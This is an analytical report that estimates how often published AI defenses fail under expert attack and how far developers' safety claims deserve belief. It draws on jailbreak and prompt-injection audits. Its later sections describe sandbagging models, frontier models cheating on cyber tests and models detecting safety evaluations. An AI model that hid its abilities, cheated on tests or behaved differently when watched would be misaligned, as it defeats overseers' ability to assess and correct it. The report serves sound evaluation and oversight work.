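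A second approach is to give a public authority the right to demand access. The European Union's AI Act refers only to access through the programming interface (API) and through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Draft EU rules would extend this to a model's parameters, the computers it runs on and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, supports the draft because some risks don't show up in tests through the API, and because clear rules would make long legal battles over access less likely. With such a right in place, testers would not need to stay on good terms with a developer, but the authority would have to protect some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

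An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund for independent assessments, because charitable support is unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum would organize the first contributions. A tester paid from a common fund would have less to fear from criticizing one company. But the forum is an industry body, so the fund would need managers whom the companies can't replace over results they dislike.

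State audits also face political opposition. Illinois passed its law despite strong objections from the Trump administration, which opposes state regulation of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden also describes the state laws as a growing patchwork for companies to navigate, although the three frontier laws are much alike. It is also hard to find enough auditors who know how to attack these systems. MultiState notes that the field had about a year and a half to build that expertise before the 2028 start date, and some of the organizations best placed to provide it are still negotiating with OpenAI over what they can see.

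## Estimating the base rate

Published audits have reported failures in between 16 and 100 per cent of the defenses they tested. Most of the samples are small, so chance explains some of the spread, but more of it comes from differences in what the testers counted as a failure and how they picked the defenses.

### The counts side by side

| Audit | How the testers picked defenses | What counts as a failure | Failures | Estimated rate (%) | 95 per cent interval (%) |
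|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, image detectors | Nearly all detectors then published | Informed attacker gets past it | 10 of 10 | 92 | 72 to 99.8 |
| Athalye and colleagues, image defenses | All that met a stated rule at one conference | Auditors circumvent it, fully or partly | 7 of 9 | 73 | 44 to 93 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, image defenses | For variety, from three conferences | Auditors circumvent it | 13 of 13 | 93 | 77 to 99.8 |
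| Croce and colleagues, test-time image defenses | For variety | Loses more than 10 points of accuracy | 5 of 9 | 55 | 26 to 81 |
| Croce and Hein, image classifiers | Those they could obtain | Loses more than 10 points | 13 of 49 | 27 | 16 to 40 |
| Croce and Hein, same classifiers | Those they could obtain | Loses more than 30 points | 8 of 49 | 18 | 9 to 29 |
| Nasr and colleagues, language-model defenses | For variety | Attack succeeds more than half the time | 12 of 12 | 93 | 75 to 99.8 |
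| Zhan and colleagues, prompt injection defenses | Common kinds, rebuilt by the testers | Attack succeeds more than half the time | 8 of 8 | 90 | 66 to 99.7 |

Some of these counts are open to argument. Tramèr and colleagues set their own standard for circumventing a defense, and their 13 include the image-blending defense, whose accuracy fell from the reported 57 per cent to 43.9 per cent. If a defense had to lose more than half its reported accuracy to count, the total would be 12 at most. *AutoAdvExBench* puts the number of defenses broken in the 2018 audit at eight instead of seven, although Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both papers.

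All nine claims checked in the 2022 audit of test-time defenses were overstated, but only five by more than 10 points. With a 30-point threshold, the count is three or four, depending on whether the drop for closed-loop control is measured from its claimed accuracy (more than 30 points) or from the accuracy the auditors measured before their adaptive attack (slightly less than 30).

The count of 12 out of 12 for language models uses results on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the seven defenses that the auditors added to an existing model. On GPT-5 Mini, their attack succeeded less than half the time against two of those seven, which would lower the count to 10 out of 12.

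### From a count to an estimate

Thirteen breaks in 13 attempts don't prove that experts could break every defense. Suppose that a fraction p of comparable defenses would fail the same audit, and that each one fails or survives independently of the others. The probability of k failures among n defenses is then proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. A forecaster with no other information might start by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Bayes's rule combines this prior with the results to give a beta distribution for p, whose average is

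(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This beta-binomial estimate is also the probability that the next comparable defense will fail. The formula adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary survivor to the real results. It gives 8/11, or 73 per cent, for seven failures out of nine; 14/15, or 93 per cent, for 13 out of 13; and 14/51, or 27 per cent, for 13 out of 49.

The intervals in the table also come from the beta distribution. For 7 of 9, if the assumptions hold, there is a 95 per cent probability that p lies between 44 and 93 per cent. The choice of prior has little effect. A common alternative adds half a failure and half a survivor instead of one of each, which changes the three estimates to 75, 96 and 27 per cent.

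### Changing the definition

In the AutoAttack results, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on how large a drop in accuracy counts as a failure, even with the same models and attack. If any drop counts, 48 of the 49 models failed, or 98 per cent. With a threshold of 5 points, 21 models failed, or 43 per cent. The rate falls to 27 per cent at 10 points and 18 per cent at 30 points.

The choice of definition can therefore shift the estimate by 78 percentage points. The uncertainty from sampling at the 10-point threshold spans only 24 points, from 16 to 40 per cent. Testing several hundred more models would narrow that interval but would not settle which threshold to use.

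Two thresholds can also give the same count for different sets of models. In Croce and Hein's results, eight models lost more than 30 points and eight lost more than half their reported accuracy, but only seven models are in both groups. One fell from 68.7 per cent to 36.5, a drop of 32 points that left it with just over half its reported accuracy. Another fell from 15.5 per cent to almost zero, but it started too low to lose 30 points. A threshold in points can therefore miss severe failures in defenses whose reported accuracy was low.

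### Changing the sample

Auditors who choose defenses for variety leave out near-duplicates. *AutoAdvExBench*, for example, includes only one or a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, on the grounds that an attack that works on one would probably work on the rest. This saves effort, but it also raises the measured failure rate, because adversarial training is the approach that has held up best.

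The 2018 audit shows how large the effect can be. It included two adversarially trained models, and both survived. Without them, the count would be 7 of 7 and the estimate 89 per cent. If the conference had instead accepted ten more variants of adversarial training and all had survived, the count would be 7 of 19 and the estimate 38 per cent, even though the attacks and the seven broken defenses would be the same.

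The same thing could happen with language models. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL, which limits an agent's actions with ordinary software. Suppose they had included CaMeL and two similar defenses, Progent and DRIFT, and all three had held. The count would have been 12 of 15 and the estimate 76 per cent instead of 93. The twelve defenses in the audit were also chosen for variety, so they can't establish what is true of most defenses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it cites the audit to say that adaptive attacks "can bypass most existing guardrails".

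The share of papers that fail is a different base rate from the share of new ideas that fail. The AutoAttack sample includes many variants of adversarial training, so its failure rate is closer to the share of papers that fail. The failure rate in the expert audits is closer to the share of new ideas that fail, so it is the better estimate for an entirely new kind of defense.

The estimated break rate depends on the strength of the attacks as well as on how the defenses were selected. At the same 10-point threshold, it is 27 per cent for the AutoAttack sample and 55 per cent for the test-time defenses, whose auditors also tailored attacks to the defenses.

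### Failed attacks and shared flaws

Attacks that fail are hard to publish. Suppose half of all comparable defenses can be broken, and researchers publish every successful attack but only one in five unsuccessful ones. For every 100 attacks, readers would see 50 successes and 10 failures, and would conclude that 83 per cent of defenses can be broken.

The expert audits partly avoid this problem by reporting every defense selected, including the two that survived in 2018. But an audit in which most defenses held might never have been published, or the researchers might have kept looking for weaker targets. Some successful attacks also go unpublished, which biases the estimate in the other direction. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, academics generally don't regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to present a flaw that affects many defenses at once.

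Defenders also leave out attacks that fail, sometimes for good reasons. *APEX* (2026) presents a defense for AI agents and reports that no adaptive attack succeeded on two benchmarks. Its designers also tried the *AutoDojo* attack on a third benchmark, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model, but left it out of their main adaptive tests because it did little better than the original attacks. They disclosed the omission, and they were right not to present a weak attack as proof of robustness. Still, anyone who collects only headline results will miss attacks like this one.

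The beta-binomial estimate also assumes that results are independent, but defenses often share flaws. The 13 models that lost more than 10 points under AutoAttack came from only ten papers. Counting papers instead of models gives 10 of 32, for an estimate of 32 per cent. Defenses from different papers share flaws too, since a few techniques for getting around masked gradients defeated most of the 2018 defenses.

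Survey statisticians account for dependence by calculating an effective sample size, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the 13 defenses in the 2020 audit would count as about four independent ones. The estimate would fall only from 93 to 83 per cent, but the bottom of the interval would drop from 77 to 47 per cent. The true correlation is unknown, so these figures only illustrate how much the narrow intervals depend on treating the results as independent.

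Adding up the audits makes the problem worse. The counts of 7 of 9, 13 of 13, 12 of 12 and 8 of 8 total 40 of 42, which gives an estimate of 93 per cent and an interval of 84 to 99. That precision is false because Carlini worked on three of the four audits, so much of the result reflects what one group of experts can break and chooses to attack. The two language-model audits also share some defenses, which the total counts twice. Adding AutoAttack's sample would cause more double counting, because it overlaps with the 2020 expert audit.

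### The papers nobody has audited

*AutoAdvExBench* gives the best available count of image defenses. Its designers started with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern attacks on machine learning, and a language model then picked out 1,652 that might propose a defense against adversarial examples. The designers accepted false positives at this stage, so the number of real defenses is lower.

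They then dropped papers that didn't link to code and sorted the rest by hand. This left 211 papers that certainly proposed defenses and differed meaningfully from one another. They could get the code to run for only 46 of these.

By the same paper's count, later work has shown just over thirty published defenses to be ineffective, or about 2 per cent of the 1,652 candidates. The paper's sources for this figure don't include the 2018 audit, but adding that audit's seven breaks would still leave the share below 3 per cent.

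The 2 per cent is a lower bound, because it assumes that every defense without a published break would survive an audit. Assuming instead that every unaudited defense would fail gives an upper bound of about 98 per cent. The gap between the bounds equals the share of defenses nobody has audited. Without some assumption about those defenses, the audits provide almost no information about the failure rate of the whole field.

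Using the smaller list of 211 still leaves wide bounds. Even if it contained every defense known to be broken and all 22 papers whose models lost no more than 10 points under AutoAttack, the bounds would be about 15 and 90 per cent. A perfect audit of all 46 papers with working code would leave 165 of the 211 unresolved, so the bounds would still be 78 percentage points apart.

We can narrow the bounds with stronger assumptions, such as that unaudited defenses would do at least as badly under expert attack as Croce and Hein's models did under AutoAttack. This is plausible, because a tailored attack is stronger than AutoAttack and most of those models came from papers at leading conferences. At least two of the 32 papers had been rejected by a conference, and both of their models lost more than 20 points. But reviewers accepted the other eight papers with drops of more than 10 points, so they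 are far from reliable.

Another plausible assumption is that unaudited defenses would do no worse than those the experts picked. Under both assumptions, the failure rate is between 27 and 93 per cent, depending partly on the threshold. The range is still wide, but even at its low end failures are not rare.

Missing code could bias the record either way. Authors who share their code may be more careful, but they also make their defenses easier to break. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a model's training so that it misbehaves when its input contains a particular trigger. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) offers a rare view of a larger set of papers, surveying 183 on backdoor defenses. About 80 per cent provided code, but only about 58 per cent considered an attacker who adapts to the defense (67 per cent at security conferences and 55 per cent at AI conferences).

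Abad and colleagues then re-tested a small selection of the defenses, favoring recent ones with working code and covering the main types. On ImageNet, only one defense reduced the attack's success to almost zero while keeping the model accurate on ordinary images. More than 73 per cent of the surveyed defenses had been tested on the easier MNIST or CIFAR-10 datasets, and only about 20 per cent on ImageNet. These results don't establish a failure rate for all 183 defenses, but they give no reason to think that unaudited ones are unusually strong.

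### A competition with a complete list of entries

Cryptography offers a comparison with a known denominator. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST began a competition for encryption and digital-signature methods that would resist quantum computers. It posted 69 complete submissions the following year, and anyone could try to break them. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) checked what had happened to all 69.

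Bernstein counted a submission as broken if published work showed that its smallest serious version was easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. NIST had set that level as the minimum. In doubtful cases, he counted the submission as unbroken.

| Group of submissions | Broken by November 2023 | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 33 of 69 | 48 |
| Those still unbroken after the first round | 12 of 48 | 25 |
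| Those NIST selected for the second round | 10 of 28 | 36 |

Nearly half of the submissions failed, even though their designers knew that rivals would attack them and NIST had told them exactly what level of security to meet. Here too, the rate depends on what counts as broken. For 20 of the 69 (29 per cent), researchers demonstrated an attack or described one that needs very little computing. For the other 13, they estimated how much computing an attack would need, and in some cases the amount was impractically large. One submission, EMBLEM, missed the target by a factor of only about 128.

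Researchers broke 21 submissions, or 30 per cent, during the first round, which lasted a little over a year. Bernstein cites a similar earlier estimate for the 15 entries in the competition that produced AES, with about one in three broken within 12 months. The 48 submissions that survived the first round then failed at an average rate of about 6 per cent a year. Surviving a year of public attack therefore made a submission much less likely to be broken, but did not remove the risk. NIST advanced a method called SIKE to the fourth round in 2022, and a few weeks later researchers broke it with an attack that took about ten minutes on a single processor core.

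Ten of the 28 surviving submissions that NIST's experts selected later failed, compared with two of the 20 they passed over. Bernstein calculates that random selection would produce a gap this large less than 1 per cent of the time. He suggests that NIST may have favored fast methods that were less secure, or that its choices attracted more attackers. But he notes that the results are not independent, because four related submissions were broken by the same line of attack. Counting those four as one would reduce the failures among NIST's picks to 7 of 25, or 28 per cent.

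The 48 per cent is a minimum, because some of the unbroken submissions may have undiscovered flaws. AI systems are now among the attackers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic's Claude found new ways for a quantum computer to attack the standards based on Kyber and Dilithium, two of the 69 submissions. The attack would need many times more operations than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Breaking AES-128 takes roughly 10⁴³ operations by NIST's estimate, so neither submission counts as broken under Bernstein's rule.

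Claude did better against HAWK, a candidate in NIST's later competition for signature methods. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), Claude found an attack that recovers the secret key of HAWK-256 in under four hours on one large server. But HAWK-256 is a reduced version meant as a challenge for attackers, and Bernstein's rule leaves out versions clearly labeled as toys. A careful count would therefore not list HAWK as broken, even though a headline could describe it that way.

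The later competition can't yet provide a second failure rate. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2024), in *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*, explain that NIST checked the 40 candidates it accepted only for completeness, not security. That makes the 40 a good starting sample. NIST then advanced 15 of them, two of which merged, but it also weighed speed, size and design, so a dropped candidate wasn't necessarily broken.

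The 48 per cent doesn't carry over directly to AI defenses. Cryptographers have a precise target and decades of experience with attacks, both of which should help them avoid design mistakes. On the other hand, hundreds of skilled people had years to attack the NIST submissions, while most AI defenses have never faced a determined outsider. The comparison shows that a failure rate near one-half is possible even when every submission is counted, not just the weak ones.

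### Estimates for three kinds of failure

Almost all image defenses overstate their robustness to some degree. The estimated share is 96 per cent from the AutoAttack results and 91 per cent from the audit of test-time defenses, though the typical drop under AutoAttack was only about 4 points. A reasonable estimate for the share that overstate it by more than 10 points is 27 to 55 per cent, with the higher end better suited to unfamiliar designs and the lower end to variants of adversarial training. Language-model papers report too many different measures to support a similar estimate.

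A reasonable estimate is that 45 to 93 per cent of published defenses collapse under expert attack. The low end comes from the test-time defenses, four of which lost more than half their reported accuracy, and the high end from the audits in which every defense fell. The best single figure is the 2018 audit's 73 per cent, because that audit followed a fixed rule for selecting defenses, but it covered only nine. The range applies to new ideas for making a model or filter resist attack. It is probably too high for adversarial training and for strict limits on what an agent can do, but neither has had enough independent tests to give a separate figure.

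Deployed systems need separate estimates for skilled testers who keep trying and for a fixed set of attacks. The UK AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks and found one in every system it tested, but didn't report the number of systems. GAO's investigators got dangerous help from all four chatbots they tested, which gives an estimate of 83 per cent, with an interval of 48 to 99.5 per cent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial systems. If all 19 were broken at least once, the estimate is 95 per cent. A range of 80 to nearly 100 per cent is therefore reasonable for skilled, persistent attackers.

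These figures count whether a system ever fails, so they can be high even when most attacks don't work. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), Opus 4.8 resisted 89 per cent of attacks from the family that worked best against it. But the study calls even the best models "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". It also found that a new version can be less robust than the previous one.

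The rate is lower against a fixed set of attacks, but much less certain. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in two of the four models on its leaderboard, which gives an estimate of 50 per cent, with an interval of 15 to 85 per cent because the sample is so small.

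## How much weight a developer's safety claim should get

The base rate describes defenses in general. A reader judging one developer's claim also needs to know how much a favorable test should change the estimate for that product. Bayes's rule gives an answer, but it is easy to make a mistake before applying it.

### Counting the same claim twice

Suppose a reader believes that experts could break 90 per cent of new defenses, then finds a paper whose authors tried and failed to break their own defense. The reader might start with a 10 per cent chance that the defense is sound. If authors notice half of all breakable defenses before publishing, the failed attack would raise that chance to 18 per cent.

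That calculation counts the authors' test twice. The 90 per cent figure comes from audits of published defenses, nearly all of which had already passed their authors' tests. Nasr and colleagues, for example, broke twelve defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in the tests their designers reported. Defenses that failed their authors' tests mostly never became papers, so the auditors could not count them. The 10 per cent is therefore already the estimate for a defense whose authors say it works.

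A developer's safety claim should add to a reader's confidence in a defense only if the test behind it was better than the tests behind earlier published claims. For an image defense, an adaptive test by its own developers no longer meets that standard, because about ten of the thirteen teams in the 2020 audit had run one and still reached the wrong conclusion. Such a test counts slightly more for a language-model defense, because most developers in that field have relied on static tests. A paper, a company blog post and a news article about the same test should count as one piece of evidence.

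The surviving share, p, is the share of comparable published defenses that would withstand attack by experts like those who ran the audits. Those defenses are "sound" and the rest are "breakable". The base-rate ranges put p between 7 and 55 per cent for new ideas, so the examples use 10 and 50 per cent.

### What one more clean test adds

If 100 of 1,000 published defenses are sound and 900 are breakable, an outside tester with a detection power d of 0.9 who attacks them all would break 810 of the breakable ones and miss 90. The 100 sound defenses would also pass, so 100 of the 190 that pass (53 per cent) would be sound.

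A weak tester, with a detection power of 0.1, breaks only 90 of the 900 unsound defenses. Of the 910 defenses that pass, 100 are sound, so a clean result from this tester raises the estimated chance that a defense is sound only from 10 to 11 per cent.

In general, the probability that a defense is sound after a clean test is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

If a second strong tester works independently of the first, their miss rates multiply. Only 9 of the 900 breakable defenses get past both testers, so 92 per cent of the defenses that pass are sound.

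Biologists use the same formula to decide when a pest or disease has gone. In *Invasive species eradication*, Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023) imagine two islands where managers have put out poison for rats, covering all of one island but leaving large gaps on the other. Equally thorough searches find no rats on either, but the first island is more likely to be free of them because it was more likely to be free before anyone searched. Similarly, a test that finds no successful attacks is more reassuring for a variant of adversarial training, which has a good record, than for an unfamiliar kind of filter.

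The formula also shows how much detection power a test needs. To reach 95 per cent confidence with one test, a reader who starts at 50 per cent needs a detection power of about 0.95. A reader who starts at 10 per cent needs 0.994, which is more than anyone can credibly claim for a jailbreak test. Combining several different tests is a more realistic way to reach 95 per cent. *Combining information from surveys of several species* does this for a tapeworm in Scandinavia and Finland by multiplying the chances that surveys of different animals would each have missed it.

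The formula assumes that testers never report a break that isn't there. Veterinary researchers usually accept the equivalent assumption about disease tests because, when a disease is rare or absent, they investigate every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*). The assumption is reasonable for AI defenses too, if testers check their successful attacks by hand.

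Old results also lose value because companies keep changing their products. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, which examines how well Australia would detect polio, discounts earlier clean results because the virus could have arrived since. Suppose each update to a chatbot has a 10 per cent chance of making a sound system breakable and never repairs a breakable one. If a tester with a detection power of 0.3 checks every version and finds nothing, the estimated chance that the system is sound levels off at 74 per cent, however many clean results accumulate. With a detection power of 0.9, it levels off at 99 per cent.

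### Tests that miss the same things

The 92 per cent estimate for two strong tests assumes that the testers fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that the second tester has a 50 per cent chance of sharing the first one's blind spot, and so missing whatever the first missed. Then about 50 of the 90 breakable defenses that got past the first tester also get past the second, instead of 9, and the estimate falls to 67 per cent. If the second tester always shares the blind spot, the second test adds nothing and the estimate stays at 53 per cent.

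In N-version programming, several teams of software engineers write the same program separately so that their mistakes won't coincide. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with the same training tend to misread a specification in the same way.

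AI judges can also share the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine models whose errors overlapped so much that their verdicts were worth only about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Two outside teams that use different attacks but grade the results with the same model could therefore both miss the same successful jailbreak.

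Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that when an assessor isn't sure whether test results are independent, a system with no failures can sometimes deserve less confidence than one with a few. A perfect run may mean that the system is reliable, or that the tests all repeated much the same thing. A few scattered failures make the second explanation less likely. For an AI defense, a tester who reports some minor flaws has at least shown that the test can find flaws.

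A second test therefore adds most when it differs from the first in people, methods and grading. Ramsey and colleagues recommend several kinds of detection device for a similar reason, since an animal that avoids traps may still walk past a camera. But *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, warns that diverse protections may not be independent, because two that look different can still depend on the same component. It adds that a successful test of one part doesn't establish that the whole protection will work when needed. A clean test of a company's input filter, for example, doesn't show that the complete product would stop the same attacker.

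### Whether the tester would report a break

So far, the tester has published every break. Let r be the chance that a tester who finds a break discloses it. A breakable defense can now look clean either because the tester missed the flaw or because the tester found it and kept quiet. The chance of one or the other is (1 − d) + d(1 − r), which simplifies to 1 − dr. The estimate after a clean report becomes

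p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − dr))

If r is 0.8, the strong tester still breaks 810 of the 900 breakable defenses but discloses only 648 of those breaks, so 252 breakable defenses look clean. Only 28 per cent of the defenses with clean reports are sound, compared with 53 per cent when the tester discloses every break.

| Evidence after the developer's claim | Sound, if p is 10% | Sound, if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|
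| None | 10% | 50% |
| One weak clean test (d = 0.1) | 11% | 53% |
| The same, if the tester discloses 80% of breaks | 11% | 52% |
| One strong clean test (d = 0.9) | 53% | 91% |
| The same, if the tester discloses 80% of breaks | 28% | 78% |
| Two independent strong clean tests | 92% | 99% |

When a test is weak, it hardly matters whether the tester reports every break, because the tester finds few to hide. When a test is strong, the 20 per cent of discovered breaks that go unreported can outnumber the ones the tester misses. In the example, the tester conceals 162 breakable defenses and misses 90. If testers disclose only four breaks in five, even one who finds every flaw can raise the estimate only from 10 to 36 per cent. A developer that gives testers excellent access but controls what they publish loses much of the benefit of that access.

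Developers can also choose which test results to publish, even if they describe each published test in full. Suppose a developer commissions five strong, independent tests and publishes only one, which the defense passed. If a breakable defense has a 10 per cent chance of passing each test, it has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least one of the five (1 − 0.9⁵). A reader who was initially 10 per cent confident that the defense was robust should therefore raise that to only 21 per cent, compared with 53 per cent if the developer had planned and run a single test.

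Nobody has measured r for AI companies, but there are reasons to think it is below 1. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only four of 13 companies evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. The four were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, and only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. The index suggests that companies publish tests of ability because high scores help sales, while reports of risk could expose them to lawsuits. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that developers will be reluctant to publish stress tests that reveal weak safeguards.

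A reader has to allow for what developers' safety documents leave out. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) cites cybersecurity research showing that voluntary disclosures are often incomplete and that formal reporting rules can make them more specific and useful. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) takes roughly the view that selective disclosure affects every kind of voluntary reporting and is no reason to single out AI safety claims, which is a fair defense of publishing such documents. It proposes outside audits and checks by the platforms that host models.

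Some critics worry more about whether a company's tests find flaws (d) than about whether the company publishes them (r). David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in October 2026 that AI firms are not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He complained that the rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. A hurried test is less likely to find a flaw, even if the company publishes everything it finds. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

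A small rule change could make a developer's silence informative. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block an assessor's findings but require it to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. Suppose the developer blocks one in five reports of a break and, for unrelated reasons, one in twenty clean reports. A reader who starts with 50 per cent confidence in the safety claim and learns that a strong test took place but its findings were blocked should lower that to 21 per cent. Without the disclosure, the reader wouldn't know that an assessment had taken place.

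### Why an admission deserves more belief

A working attack is evidence that a defense is breakable however the tester found it, but the value of a clean result depends on how thorough the search was. The difference is large even when testers sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a weak tester finds a break in 10 per cent of breakable defenses and wrongly reports one in 2 per cent of sound defenses. A reader who was 50 per cent sure that a defense was sound should be only 52 per cent sure after a clean result. After a reported break, the same reader should be 83 per cent sure that the defense is breakable.

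A report of failure is even more credible when it comes from the developer, which has every reason to check for mistakes before publishing bad news about its own product. So Anthropic's statement that Auto Mode missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands is more believable than a test of the same product that found no misses. An admitted failure rate may also understate the problem, because an attacker who learns which cases fail can concentrate on them.

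Admissions can still mislead. Rando and colleagues note that many automated judges overcount successful attacks, because they count any answer that isn't a refusal, even a harmless one. Admissions about what a model can do are less clearly against the developer's interest, since warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its ability. Companies also often announce a flaw together with the fix. The reader should believe in the flaw but treat the fix as a new defense, with the usual chance of failing.

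### Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Readers may be tempted to apply the same base rate to developers' other safety claims. One common claim is that a model can't do something dangerous, such as carry out a long cyberattack. This resembles a claim about a defense, because testers can prove that a model has an ability by demonstrating it, but failing to demonstrate it doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

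*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this mathematically. It ranks dangers by severity and uses the highest level that testers demonstrate as its estimate. The true level may be higher, but it can't be lower if the tests raise no false alarms. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity s, the chance of underestimating the danger by more than g levels is e^(−sg). Testers would fall more than one level short 14 per cent of the time if s = 2, and 61 per cent of the time if s = 0.5.

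Recent tests suggest that such underestimates are common in cybersecurity. Testers usually limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model may process on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular raised these limits for models released up to November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The larger limit cost about $10 per run on average, though a full evaluation needs many runs.

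AISI's later article *More compute, more capability* measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long the tasks would take a human. For the leading models, the estimate rose from roughly two hours to 14 when AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million. In one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

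A system card that reports a low score without the limit therefore omits essential information. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without a description of how testers drew out the ability, a statement about a model's capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and asked a second team to find out which ones. After 160 hours without being allowed to train the models, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one model that was sandbagging and wrongly flagged all three that weren't. After another 80 hours with training allowed, it got two right.

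The same experiment also gives some grounds for optimism, because training on a single correct answer to the task restored the full ability of every model that had been hiding it. The method was less useful for detecting which models were hiding abilities, because it sometimes improved honest models too. Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to restore in models built for an experiment than in models that learned to hide them in some other way. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) raises the possibility that a model could also resist reinforcement learning, a kind of training that evaluators use to draw out hidden abilities.

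There are good reasons not to carry the failure rate over. Developers know their own models well and can train them for a test, which few outsiders can do. They also usually want high scores, although they have reason to want low ones when a high score would trigger costly safeguards or delay a release. More tokens don't always help, either. Every model the institute tested on HealthBench, a set of health questions, stopped improving within its usual token limit.

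Tests can also overstate a model's abilities if the model cheats. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, five models cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. The institute reads transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published scores, but a less careful tester might report an ability that the model lacks.

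An underestimate also needn't make a developer's conclusion false. An error of 12 hours doesn't matter if a company says its model falls below a danger threshold of 40 hours, but it changes the answer if the threshold is eight hours. Readers should therefore treat a reported capability as a minimum and look at the gap between the score and the threshold. The record on defenses is a good reason to expect claims of absence to fail under better testing, but it doesn't show how often claims that a model is below a danger threshold will fail.

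### Claims that a model is well aligned

A claim that a model is well aligned means, roughly, that it pursues the goals its developers intended even when nobody is checking. Researchers have measured something close to how often an audit would catch a model that doesn't. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid confessing to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

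The agent identified the behavior in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58 per cent with the best of the extra tools, which used another model to generate many varied prompts. If we take these rates as d, a reader would learn little from a clean audit. Someone who thought the model 50 per cent likely to be well aligned would go up to 61 or 70 per cent, and someone who started at 90 per cent would go up to 93 or 96.

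A real audit could be better or worse at detecting hidden behavior than this agent was. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. But the agent knew there was a behavior to find and needed only one correct guess in ten, while an auditor with ten suspicions about a real model has no known answer to check them against. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behavior. With the best tool, the agent found it in more than 80 per cent of runs when the models had learned it from written descriptions, but the tool helped little with models that had learned it from examples and had the strongest training against confessing.

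*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes findings by Neo Research that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when someone is evaluating them, a problem that did not arise with image classifiers. If a model behaves better because it has detected the test, a larger test of the same kind will give the same false reassurance.

The record on defenses, however, comes from people who searched for the worst possible input. An alignment claim usually concerns how a model behaves when nobody is trying to corrupt it, and many models may pass because nothing is wrong with them. No audit has established what share of the models that developers called well aligned turned out not to be, so there is no value of p to put in the formula. Readers can apply the same method and the same suspicion of weak tests to alignment claims, but they have no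 basis for reusing the 10 or 50 per cent.

### Claims that a model rarely errs in ordinary use

The record of broken defenses is least relevant to claims about average performance. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 real conversations at random, has qualified people check them, and finds serious errors in 30. The rate of serious errors in such conversations is then very probably between 0.7 and 1.4 per cent. An attacker can't overturn this result, because the claim is about typical users and the sample represents them.

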